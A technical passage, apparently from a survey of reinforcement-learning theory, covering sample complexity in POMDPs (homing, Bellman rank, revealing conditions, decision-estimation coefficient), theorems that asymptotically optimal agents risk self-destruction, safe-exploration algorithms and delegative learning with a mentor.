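In the lock, a wrong action also traps the agent until the next reset. Without resets, the right sequence would lead to a reward of 1 forever (Heaven) and any wrong action to 0 forever (Hell). The agent would then make at most ten errors, because after ten steps it would be in Heaven or Hell, where no action changes the reward. The class would still have a million environments and almost every agent would end up in Hell, but the sample complexity of the class would fall from the order of a million to at most ten.

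### Imitating a reset

To compare two policies fairly, an agent has to try them from the same starting point. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2005) showed how an agent can approximate this in one continuous run. The agent uses a homing strategy, a way of acting after which the probabilities of the hidden states are nearly the same wherever it began. It does not need to know which state it ends up in. An earlier method, described in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999), relies on a simulator.

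Let B be a probability distribution over hidden states and G(B) the expected distribution after k homing actions. A homing strategy with error η satisfies

$$\left\|G(B_1)-G(B_2)\right\|_1\leq\eta$$

for any two starting distributions. Repeating it ℓ times reduces the error to $\eta^{\ell}$. If one repetition halves every difference, ten repetitions reduce it by a factor of about a thousand.

Acting at random is a homing strategy in every connected POMDP, meaning one where the agent can get from any hidden state to any other with positive probability. This is the communicating condition applied to hidden states. The strategy needs one adjustment because some environments are periodic. If there are two rooms and the only action is to switch, two agents that start in different rooms will never be in the same room at the same time. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore add a fictitious "stay" action,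 which the agent skips without using a time step. If the agent chooses between staying and switching with equal probability, it is equally likely to be in either room after one homing action, wherever it started.

Their first algorithm works in phases. In phase t, it tries every policy for t steps many times, homing after each trial. It then runs the best policy repeatedly, again homing between runs, for so long that the earlier steps hardly affect its average reward. Homing takes up a shrinking share of the time as t grows. If each homing takes about log₂ t repetitions of 100 steps each, the agent spends half its time homing when t = 1,000 and about 12 per cent when t = 10,000. With probability 1, the average reward converges to the best possible.

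Trying every policy quickly becomes impractical. With two actions and two observations, there are about two billion policies for five steps. A second algorithm acts at random for t steps, homes, and repeats this many times to estimate how likely each history is, then plans with these estimates. The time it needs to come close to the optimal average reward is polynomial in the numbers of actions and observations and in the homing time, but exponential in the time an optimal policy takes to approach its long-run average. The number of hidden states does not appear in the bound, although it can affect the homing time. With two actions and two observations, the number of trials in phase 10 is proportional to 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴.

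Even-Dar and colleagues thought that an exponential dependence was unavoidable in general, but did not prove a lower bound. The combination lock supports their view. Suppose its own dynamics return it to the first step after every ten actions. It is then a connected POMDP that needs no outside reset, and the agent still has to try about half a million sequences on average.

Homing does not help with traps. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that begins in Heaven and one that begins in Hell will never have similar distributions over states, whatever they do. If an agent can reach a trap, random homing will eventually lead it there. For disconnected POMDPs, Even-Dar and colleagues say one can hope for at most the optimal average reward of one connected component, which could be Hell.

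### Bellman rank

An agent can avoid the exponential bound if it knows enough about the structure of its environment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that the bound still holds in the lock if the agent knows only that some policy based solely on the current observation is optimal, or only that its list of value functions includes the true one. But if the true value function is on the list and depends only on the current observation and action, and transitions are deterministic, their algorithm finds a good policy. The number of episodes it needs is proportional to log N, where N is now the number of candidate value functions.

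Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, removed that requirement. Their agent starts with N candidate functions, each of which predicts the remaining reward in an episode for every observation and action. (The observation may include the whole history.) A correct function must be consistent from one step to the next. If it predicts 0.8 now, the agent receives no reward, and it then predicts 0.5, it is off by 0.3. The average Bellman error of a function f at step h is

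$$\mathrm{err}_h(f,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(o,a)-\left(r+f(o',a')\right)\right].$$

Here o, a and r are the observation, action and reward at step h, and o′ and a′ are the next observation and action. The agent follows a policy π before step h and then takes the actions that f rates highest.

Each candidate also defines a policy, so these errors form an N × N table for each step, with a row for every function and a column for every policy. The Bellman rank M is an upper bound on the rank of these tables, which is roughly the number of independent ways a candidate can be wrong. In an MDP with S states, a function's average error is the sum of its errors in each state, weighted by how likely π is to reach that state, so the rank is at most S, however many candidates there are. In a POMDP, if the candidates use only the current observation, the rank is at most the number of hidden states, even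 if the observations are camera images that never repeat.

The algorithm, OLIVE, repeats three steps:

1. Choose the remaining candidate that predicts the highest reward for the whole episode, and run its policy many times. If the policy earns about as much as predicted, stop and return it.
2. Otherwise, find a step at which the candidate's average Bellman error is large. Run the policy again, but choose the action at that step at random.
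3. Use the results to estimate every remaining candidate's error at that step, and remove those with large errors.

Without sampling noise, each removal at a given step imposes a linear equation on the surviving candidates. When OLIVE next finds an error at that step, the equation it adds must be independent of the earlier ones, because the new candidate satisfied all of those. In M dimensions this can happen at most M times per step. With sampling noise included, OLIVE comes within ε of the best consistent candidate, with probability at least 1−δ, after about

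$$\frac{M^{2}H^{3}A}{\varepsilon^{2}}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

episodes, up to smaller logarithmic factors and for total rewards between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.05, going from a million candidates to a trillion multiplies this bound by only 1.8.

The lock satisfies only one of the two conditions at a time. If the candidates can use the whole history, they include the true value function, but the Bellman rank is about $A^{H-1}$, or 262,000 for ten steps. If they can use only the current observation, the rank is at most 20, but none of them can be correct, because the value of an action depends on whether an earlier action was wrong, which the observation does not reveal.

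OLIVE needs resets because it runs the same policy many times from the same starting distribution. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, a single check in step 1 takes nearly three million episodes, times a logarithmic factor. In a connected environment, an agent should be able to use homing instead of resets, since a small error in the starting distribution changes an episode's expected reward only slightly. OLIVE saves data but not computation, because it has to go through every candidate function.

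### Observations that reveal the state

Bellman rank is most useful when the agent can judge an action from its current observation. In many POMDPs, the agent has to remember earlier observations to work out which state it is in. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) studied this case for finite numbers of states and observations in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* They ruled out the lock by requiring observations to carry at least some information about the hidden state.

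Suppose the lock has a lamp that is on 55 per cent of the time in good states and 45 per cent of the time in bad ones. One glance at the lamp gives the agent little information, but the agent can try each first action in 1,000 episodes and compare how often the lamp is on afterwards. Once it has found the right first action, it can do the same for the second, and so on. It needs at most 4 × 10 × 1,000 = 40,000 episodes, compared with about half a million without the lamp.

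The general condition uses the matrix of probabilities of each observation in each hidden state. The POMDP is α-weakly revealing if, at every step, the smallest of this matrix's S singular values is at least α. For the lamp, α is 0.1. If the smallest singular value were zero, two mixtures of hidden states with no state in common would give every observation the same probability as each other.

Their algorithm, OMLE, keeps all POMDPs that explain the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Before each episode, it picks the one with the highest optimal value and follows its optimal policy. As with PEL, this combines likelihoods with optimism. The permitted difference in log-likelihood grows with the number of unknown probabilities in the model, which is about H(S²A + SO) for O observations. This number plays the part of log N. After k episodes, the regret is at most

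$$\mathrm{poly}\left(S,A,O,H,\tfrac1\alpha,\log\tfrac{k}{\delta}\right)\sqrt{k}$$

with probability at least 1−δ.

The bound has to grow as α shrinks, because Liu and colleagues prove that some weakly revealing POMDPs require on the order of 1/(αH) episodes, or $A^{H-1}$ if that is smaller. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) proves further lower bounds using a combination lock whose observations reveal the state only as weakly as the revealing condition allows.

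If there are more hidden states than observations, no single observation can distinguish all the states. Liu and colleagues then require only that the next m observations together distinguish them. OMLE follows its policy for part of an episode and then acts at random to see what the later observations reveal. The number of episodes it needs may grow like a power of $A^m$. Liu and colleagues prove that a factor of $A^{m-1}$ is unavoidable, because the hidden part of the problem can still be a combination lock about m steps long.

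These results also assume episodes with resets, so random exploration does no lasting harm. In an environment with traps and no resets, an agent that acts at random to learn what state it is in might fall into a trap before it can use what it learned.

OMLE is impractical to run because even planning in a known POMDP is intractable in general. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives a learning algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time under a similar assumption about the observations.

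### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, looked for a quantity that would determine how hard any class is to learn. In their framework, the learner chooses a policy for each episode, observes what happens, and starts again. Its current estimate of the environment is a reference model $\bar M$. The decision-estimation coefficient is

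$$\mathrm{dec}_c(\bar M)=\inf_{p}\,\sup_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\left[V^{*}_{M}-V^{\pi}_{M}-c\,D^{2}\!\left(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\right)\right].$$

The learner chooses a probability distribution p over policies, and then an opponent picks the worst environment M in the class. M(π) is the distribution of what the learner observes when it follows π in M. D² is the squared Hellinger distance used in the proof for BayesExp, which is the sum of squared differences between square roots of probabilities. The opponent maximizes the reward the learner loses minus a penalty, weighted by c, for observations that distinguish M from the reference model. The coefficient is large when the learner can lose a lot of reward without getting much evidence that the reference model is wrong.

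The upper bound follows almost directly. In each episode, the expected loss is at most the coefficient plus c times the expected D² between the true environment and the estimate. If the estimate is a Bayes mixture that starts with equal weights, the expected values of D² add up to at most log N, by an argument like the one for BayesExp. Over T episodes, therefore,

$$\text{expected regret}\;\leq\; T\,\sup_{\bar M}\mathrm{dec}_c(\bar M)+c\log N .$$

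For A slot machines, the coefficient is of order A/c, and the best choice of c gives regret of order √(AT log N).

Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every algorithm, based on a version of the coefficient restricted to environments close to the reference model. This lower bound does not contain the log N term, so the two bounds can differ by at least that much.

In the combination lock without noise, take a broken lock that never opens as the reference model. The learner's best choice is to try all sequences with equal probability, which gives a coefficient of

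$$1-\frac{1+2c}{A^{H}} .$$

This stays close to 1 unless c is comparable to $A^H$. If the class includes the broken lock, the upper bound is uninformative for the first 7.3 million episodes, which is about log N ≈ 14 times the number of attempts a learner needs on average.

Heaven or Hell is easy in this framework if the agent can live many times. Suppose a life in Heaven is worth 1 and a life in Hell 0. For c = 0.86, the coefficient is at most zero, so the expected regret over any number of lives is at most 0.86 × log 2, or about 0.6 of one life. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5, all of it from the first life, before the agent knows which door is good. An agent with only one life therefore has a 50 per cent chance of spending it in Hell, while the same expected loss is negligible over a thousand lives.

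## Exploration when the agent can be destroyed, 2012 to 2026

An agent with a single life in Heaven or Hell takes its only risk at the first step. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider environments where the danger never goes away. They prove that an agent that learns to act optimally in every computable environment keeps experimenting until, almost surely, it either destroys itself or loses the ability to destroy itself.

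### The destruction theorems

The theorems concern events, which are sets of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent is destroyed. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are a computable policy, a kind of situation that a program can recognise from the history, a number of steps k and a probability p > 0 such that

- the situation recurs infinitely often, and
- whenever it occurs, following the policy for k steps causes the event with probability at least p.

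If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible.

Suppose a robot works on a pier. Whenever it is at the landward end, driving straight ahead for 20 steps takes it over the edge with probability p. As long as it keeps returning to the landward end, its destruction is accessible infinitely often. Destruction becomes inaccessible if someone puts up a permanent fence and the robot has no other way to destroy itself. The definition of "inaccessible" also covers dangers that are still possible but whose probability per attempt shrinks towards zero.

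The theorems also require a "No Heaven" assumption, which says that the agent's value in the true environment, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, must not come arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not do so for nearly all of an effective horizon. The pier satisfies this assumption because the robot's value there is about 0.5.

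Under this assumption, Theorem 1 states that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For the event "the agent is destroyed", this means that the agent either dies or eventually has no recognisable way left to cause its own death. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of ability before self-destruction became impossible. The word seems too strong in some cases, because a guard who always stops the robot before the edge may leave it able to do everything useful.

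The paper deliberately leaves "destruction" undefined. The theorem applies whether the word is taken to mean that all future rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything.

Theorem 2 shows that, for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. A danger is regularly accessible if the dangerous situation makes up a positive fraction of all steps in the long run. The theorem only concerns such dangers because these agents may neglect situations that take up a vanishing share of their time. If the robot is at the landward end only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, Theorem 1 applies to the danger there but Theorem 2 does not.

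### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof uses the same device as the 2011 impossibility result, a reward that might appear the next time the agent tries something. Suppose the robot completes the 20-step drive twice, survives both times, and never completes it again, although it keeps returning to the landward end. A second environment is identical to the real one until the robot completes a third drive, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, so the agent has to succeed there too. Since the third drive never happens, the robot sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way.

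If the robot infinitely often drives 19 steps and then turns back, it is infinitely often one action away from Heaven in the second environment. The optimal value at those moments is 1, but the robot's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin because the robot behaves just as it does in the real environment, which has no Heaven. The agent is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal. If the robot drives 19 steps only finitely often, the same argument works with an environment that rewards the 19-step drive, and so on down to a single step.

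A strongly asymptotically optimal agent therefore carries out every computable plan, of any finite length, infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at some plan destroys it with probability at least p, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most

$$(1-p)^{n},$$

which goes to zero. With p = 1 per cent, 500 attempts leave a 0.7 per cent chance of survival.

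Thompson sampling, Inq and the version of BayesExp for infinite classes try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Unlike these agents, he never tested the idea, and so accepted that he might be missing something wonderful.

### What the theorems cover

The theorems do not establish when the agent will be destroyed, because an agent can copy a cautious policy for its first billion steps, start exploring afterwards, and still be asymptotically optimal.

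They also don't require the agent to take a large risk at any one time. Suppose exploration destroys the agent with probability 1/t at step t. At step one million, the risk over the next 500 steps is about 0.05 per cent, which hardly lowers the agent's discounted value. But its chance of surviving from step one million to step one billion is 1 in 1,000. The agent is nearly optimal before its death by any discounted measure with a horizon of a few hundred steps, and it counts as optimal afterwards. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this leniency towards trapped agents as one reason why theorists usually assume ergodic environments.

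Agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic MDPs were already known to fall into traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider their own result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret.

The same proof applies to error counts. Suppose that, for some ε, an agent makes only finitely many errors in every computable environment, and that its value in the true one stays below 1 − ε by some margin. If it gave up on the drive, it would be more than ε below the optimum infinitely often in the second environment, which contradicts the finite count. A finite error count in every computable environment therefore has the same consequence as strong asymptotic optimality. (Inq achieves such a count.)

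The argument requires an infinite class of environments, with a hidden Heaven behind the third drive in one, behind the fourth in another, and so on. The theorem therefore does not apply to MERL and BayesExp with a finite number N of environments. Their exploration ends after a bounded number of phases, but this does not make it safe. If each phase had a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, BayesExp would survive the nine phases it needs in Heaven or Hell with 91 per cent probability. But its bound for ten environments, with γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, allows about 155,000 phases, and an agent that needed even a thousand would almost certainly be destroyed.

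### Replies to the theorems

When Cohen presented the paper in the LessWrong post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, one commenter objected that the class of all computable environments includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this will not happen, the commenter argued, so they can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that one can only be "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Both seem right. The proof relies on strange environments, but Heaven or Hell contains only two simple environments and poses the same dilemma.

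Another commenter asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimal agents, which can decide that an experiment is not worth the risk. The paper calls this behaviour reasonable and gives an example, similar to the job and the lever, in which the agent experiments early in its life but gives up for good if a test at step 100 fails.

Cohen answered on the forum that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. The dogmatic prior supports his argument. A Bayes-optimal agent can choose a better compromise between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing guarantees that it will choose a good one.

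The most constructive reply came in a draft summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*. Its writer agreed that an agent cannot always satisfy a safety constraint without a mentor who already does, but thought some exploration could still be safe. People try new foods they may not like because they are confident the food won't kill them. An agent with a good model could likewise explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that no lasting harm will follow.

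In the methods below, that confidence comes from prior knowledge, which Plaut and colleagues list as one of the ways around the Heaven or Hell problem. Most of these methods apply only to finite MDPs.

### Keeping a way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) proposed that an agent should explore only where it can probably return to where it started. They compared such an agent to a novice flying a model helicopter, who at first keeps it low enough to land safely if he switches it off.

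The agent starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible MDPs. It leaves home under an exploration policy and continues until a random recall time, when it has to switch to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy brings the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief, the recall time and chance. (Here δ is the required probability of success, not the permitted probability of failure.)

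A single return policy has to work for the agent's whole belief. Suppose a valley has two paths out, one leading home and the other over a cliff, and the agent considers both arrangements equally likely. If it enters the valley, a way home certainly exists, but the agent does not know which path it is, so its chance of getting back is only 1/2.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether δ-safe policies exist, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces the belief with one MDP that has the average transition probabilities, and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. For a state s and action a, the penalty is the size of

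$$\sigma_{s,a}=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(0,\;P_{s,a,s'}-\mathbb{E}[P_{s,a,s'}]\right)\right],$$

where P is the unknown transition probability and the expectations are over the belief. If a landing succeeds with probability 1 or 0.9, each equally likely, the agent's true chance of landing is 0.95. The penalty is 0.05, so the algorithm credits it with only 0.90. The agent may therefore turn down some safe trips, but it never accepts one that fails the original condition. It first computes the best return policy and then the best exploration policy within the limit, and repeats both computations after every step. The method can handle grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

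This guarantee applies at each step, given what the agent believes at the time. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) point out in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that such guarantees are too weak for an agent that must survive many steps. If an agent has an independent 0.1 per cent risk of being destroyed at each step, its chance of surviving 3,000 steps is about 5 per cent.

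### Judging a place before going there

To be safe over a whole run, an agent has to know that an action is harmless before first trying it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) achieves this by assuming that safety changes gradually from state to state. The agent knows exactly where each action leads, but it doesn't know each state's safety score, which must never fall below a threshold h. It knows that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and it starts in a set of states it knows to be safe.

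If the score is at least 3 above the threshold at the agent's position and changes by at most 1 per metre, every state within 3 metres is safe. The agent can visit those states, take new measurements and extend the safe region. Because the measurements are noisy, the agent models the scores with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, and judges safety by the lower end of its confidence interval for each score.

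SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, enters a new state only if the state is safe, reachable and has a safe route back. Among the safe states whose measurement could enlarge the safe region, it chooses the one with the greatest uncertainty. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ over the entire run, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, finds every state that any algorithm could show to be safe at the chosen accuracy. The algorithm does not maximise reward, and it leaves safe areas unexplored if they lie beyond a wide enough band of unsafe states.

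Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation of a Mars rover on a real terrain map of 120 by 70 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the map included a crater that it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area. A version that checked for steep slopes but not for a way back soon got stuck. Another that checked for a way back but ignored the slopes treated the crater as escapable and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. They used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, aiming for safety at each measurement rather than over the whole run.

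### Counting errors inside a safe set

Roderick and colleagues also allow the results of actions to be random and unknown. Their agent knows the rewards, with negative ones marking danger, and learns about dangerous places from similar safe ones. For example, a tightrope walker can practise on a rope a few feet off the ground because each step changes her position in the same way as it would between two towers. The agent receives a list of such analogies and an upper limit on how much the transition probabilities of any two state-action pairs can differ.

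Random outcomes make it harder to be certain that an action is safe. If a risky action leads to a trap once in a thousand attempts, a few hundred harmless attempts prove little. The agent therefore has to know a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. If that bound is 1 per cent, an action that can lead to the trap has less than a 1 per cent chance of missing it 460 times in a row. Without a known bound, no number of attempts would be enough. The agent also needs an initial safe set in which it can move freely and, for every safe action at the edge of what it knows, sufficiently close analogies for the way back.

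Under these assumptions, the algorithm ASE ("Analogous Safe-state Exploration") guarantees with probability at least 1−δ that the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and that it is ε-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps. "Optimal" here means the best policy that stays within the set of actions from which the agent can safely return to its starting area. Every part of this set is reachable from every other, so the agent cannot keep its error count low by permanently reducing the reward it can still obtain.

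ASE has to avoid good one-way moves as well as bad ones. If a door leads to a room with twice the reward but no way back, ASE stays outside forever. This doesn't count as an error, because the reference policy stays outside too. Roderick and colleagues exclude such "safe islands" because an agent might enter a poor one and never get out.

The bound requires a number of observations per state-action pair that grows as the fourth power of a horizon H, which depends partly on how long the agent takes to travel between safe states. For ten states and H = 100, this is about a billion observations per pair, before constants. Roderick and colleagues say they did not try to make the bound tight. In their experiments, ASE made far fewer errors than the other safe methods they tested, and none of the safe methods entered an unsafe state. In a grid world of islands surrounded by danger, R-max entered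 5,016 unsafe states on average, even though it could use the same analogies.

### A known safe policy

An agent can also start with a complete policy that it knows to be safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that learns in K episodes of H steps. Each action has a reward and a cost, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit b. The agent knows a policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below b.

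At first, the agent only follows this policy. As its estimates improve, it considers other policies, using optimistic estimates of their rewards and pessimistic estimates of their costs. In each episode, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With probability at least 1−δ, no policy it follows exceeds the limit, and for large K the regret is at most of order

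$$\frac{H^{3}}{b-c_0}\sqrt{S^{3}AK}$$

up to logarithms. A smaller safety margin b − c₀ leaves less room for experiments and so makes learning slower.

"Zero violation" refers to expected costs, which matters when the harm is permanent. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the agent can crash in one episode out of a hundred on average without exceeding the limit. The limit cannot be zero, because the known policy's expected cost must be strictly below it and costs cannot be negative. The guarantee suits a system that someone can repair and restart after each crash.

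A second algorithm does not require the agent to know a safe policy, but one must exist and the agent must know its cost. The algorithm keeps the total violation below a bound that does not grow with K. But this total subtracts the unused allowance of cautious episodes from the excess of dangerous ones, so later good behaviour can cancel an earlier violation. The total therefore has the same flaw as the error count when damage is permanent.

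In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent follows its own plan during an episode but switches to a safe policy when it is too uncertain about what will happen. The regret analysis separates the reward lost by switching from the reward lost through errors in the planning model. The bound on the first loss depends on how uncertain the model is along the agent's route, so the agent relies little on the safe policy when the model's uncertainty there is low.

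### Learning when to abstain

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies how an agent can deal with irreparable harm without a mentor. The problem is a bandit, so actions do not affect later inputs, and the agent may abstain. Standard regret proofs assume that the expected loss from any one action is bounded, so the agent can try everything a few times. Here a single action can have infinite expected regret, which later success cannot make up for. The paper proves two impossibility results about when caution is necessary and how much it can achieve. It also gives a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret whenever the agent's inputs come from a fixed distribution. The agent knows in advance that abstaining is safe, but it has no such option in Heaven or Hell.

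For general environments, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) builds on the 2020 destruction result and proposes a pessimistic agent that leaves all exploration to mentors. If the mentors are safe, so is the agent, in the sense that it avoids actions they would avoid.

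## Learning with a mentor's help, 2017 to 2026

If a mentor does the exploring, the agent does not have to know beforehand which actions are safe, but it needs a rule for when to ask for help. The rule must let the agent learn to act alone, which it never does if it asks at every step, without risking a fatal action by asking too seldom. Since 2017, theorists have found algorithms that limit both the number of requests and the regret. The strongest results limit regret in the strict sense, which includes everything an agent loses after it ruins itself.

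### A mentor who knows the environment

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, began with *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a forum post about an agent that can hand over any decision to a mentor. Only the mentor knows the environment and the reward function. The environment may depend on the whole past. If the agent's countable list of hypotheses includes the true one, the agent attains nearly all of the optimal value once its horizon is long enough.

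The mentor may make mistakes, but the best action must be its most likely choice, and mistakes that would lose more value must be less likely. A comment under the post gives an estimate of how reliable the mentor has to be. Let t be the horizon and β measure the mentor's reliability. The agent acts alone whenever it expects to lose less than about $1/(\beta t^{1/3})$, which adds up to $t^{2/3}/\beta$ over the horizon. It asks the mentor at most about $t^{2/3}$ times and loses about 1/β each time to the mentor's mistakes, for the same total. So β has to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$. For a horizon of a million steps, it must be well above 10,000.

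Kosoy considers it unrealistic to assume that the mentor knows the true environment, but sees no way to drop the assumption entirely, because nobody can guarantee more than their prior knowledge allows. If the mentor only has beliefs about the environment and the agent trusts those beliefs, the agent does as well as possible according to them.

### A merely sane mentor

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, asked much less of the mentor, but restricted the environments to finite MDPs and let the agent see its rewards. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more detailed bound, which shows how the regret depends on the number of hypotheses and on how likely the mentor is to take the best action. A mentor is "sane" if, in every state,

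- it never takes an action that lowers the long-run value the agent can still attain, and
- it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some p > 0.

A mentor who plays slot machines at random is sane by this definition, since no machine does lasting damage. An agent that always deferred to such a mentor would never improve on random play, so to do better, an agent must also learn from its own actions.

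The agent has N hypotheses. Each one specifies both the transition probabilities and the mentor's policy, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight. The algorithm is Thompson sampling with a safety check:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, draw a hypothesis according to its current weight and plan to follow its long-run optimal policy.
2. Before each action, check whether the mentor might take it according to every surviving hypothesis. If so, take the action. If even one hypothesis gives it probability zero, let the mentor act instead.
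3. Update the weights using the new state and, after a request, the mentor's action. Discard every hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it takes any action that passes the check for the rest of the interval, and asks the mentor when no action passes.

The check works because a sane mentor never enters a trap. As long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, the mentor might take any action that passes the check, so the action does no lasting harm. In Heaven or Hell, for instance, the mentor always takes action 0 under one hypothesis and always takes action 1 under the other. Neither action passes, so the agent asks the mentor, who takes it to Heaven.

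The number of requests is limited because each one is informative. The agent asks for help when the hypothesis it drew gives the mentor a probability above p of taking some action that another hypothesis rules out, so watching the mentor helps to decide between them. Both hypotheses have a weight of at least η, so each request reduces the agent's uncertainty by an average on the order of ηp. The agent starts with uncertainty of only ln N, so it makes on the order of ln N/(ηp) requests, however long it runs. With ten hypotheses, p = 0.1 and η = 0.01, that is about 2,300 requests.

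Without the threshold, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could keep the agent asking the mentor for a very long time. But the threshold can also make the agent discard the true hypothesis, with probability up to about ηN, and the check then no longer protects the agent.

### The regret bound

With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most a constant times

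$$\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,T\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,T\ln N}{\eta^{2}}\left(\frac1p+A\right),$$

where A is the number of actions. The first term covers the risk of discarding the truth. The second comes from changing plans between intervals, which can leave the agent in an inconvenient state. The quantity $\bar t$ measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost and is closely related to the span in REGAL's bound. The third term is the loss from following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the fourth the loss from intervals in which the agent asks for help.

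If η shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and T grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, all four terms shrink like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. The undiscounted equivalent is regret that grows like the 3/4 power of the horizon, while the number of requests grows like the 1/4 power. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the share of reward lost therefore falls by a factor of ten, and ten times as many requests are needed.

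The worst-case bound for a single hypothesis also has a factor of N^(3/2). With the unspecified constant left out, the bound for ten hypotheses, two actions, p = 0.1 and $\bar t$ = 9 becomes informative only when the effective horizon exceeds about 280 million steps. The number of requests at that horizon is about 50,000, or one in every 5,600 steps.

The theorem also requires γ to be close enough to 1 that the policies that are best in the long run also maximise the discounted sum of rewards. This excludes cases like the action that gives a reward of 1 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a trap. At γ = 0.99 that action maximises discounted reward, but a sensible mentor never takes it.

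### Does the result need ergodicity?

Michael Cohen, who co-authored the destruction theorems, objected in a comment on Kosoy's second post that the result seemed to cover only ergodic MDPs. He pointed to a line in one of the proofs that assumes, without loss of generality, that every state is reachable from the starting state. He wrote that discarding the unreachable states might leave only a single state.

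The assumption does not support his conclusion, because it requires a route from the start to each state but no route back. Heaven and Hell are both reachable from the start, so the assumption does not remove the problem. If only one of them were reachable, there would be nothing to learn. The assumption excludes only states that the agent could not enter under any policy. Kosoy's 2019 paper begins with an MDP in which one action leads to a state with reward 0 forever, and its theorem covers that case.

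Cohen also questioned a remark that standard regret bounds apply only to episodic learning. His doubt was reasonable, because UCRL2's bound needs no resets. The 2019 paper says instead that most known bounds are either episodic or assume an environment without traps. As of March 2026, neither comment under *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* had a reply.

### Where sanity is not enough

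The definition of sanity is very easy for a mentor to meet in some environments and very hard in others. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a later post in the series, considers environments where a catastrophe, such as one caused by an unfriendly AI, can happen at any moment until someone prevents it. Every delay has some probability of causing a permanent loss, so a sane mentor must already take the best possible countermeasures and would hardly need the agent.

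Kosoy's bound also cannot extend to all environments with memory. Suppose an agent has three actions, a, b and "commit", and receives no reward until it commits. If it commits after 1,000 steps, it receives rewards for the next 1,000 steps. In one environment, the fraction of those steps that give a reward of 1 equals the fraction of its earlier actions that were a; in the other, it equals the fraction that were b. The mentor knows when to commit but chooses between a and b by coin toss until then.

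Each wrong toss loses only one reward, so the mentor seems harmless at every step, and it chooses the right letter half the time. But the agent gets no information about which letter is right until it has committed. If a fraction x of its choices are a's, it earns 1,000x in one environment and 1,000(1−x) in the other, so in one of them it loses at least half of the available reward. The losses are irreversible, but spread over so many steps that no single action looks like a trap. A finite MDP cannot reproduce the example for every horizon, because it would need a separate state for each possible count.

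### Doing at least as well as the mentor

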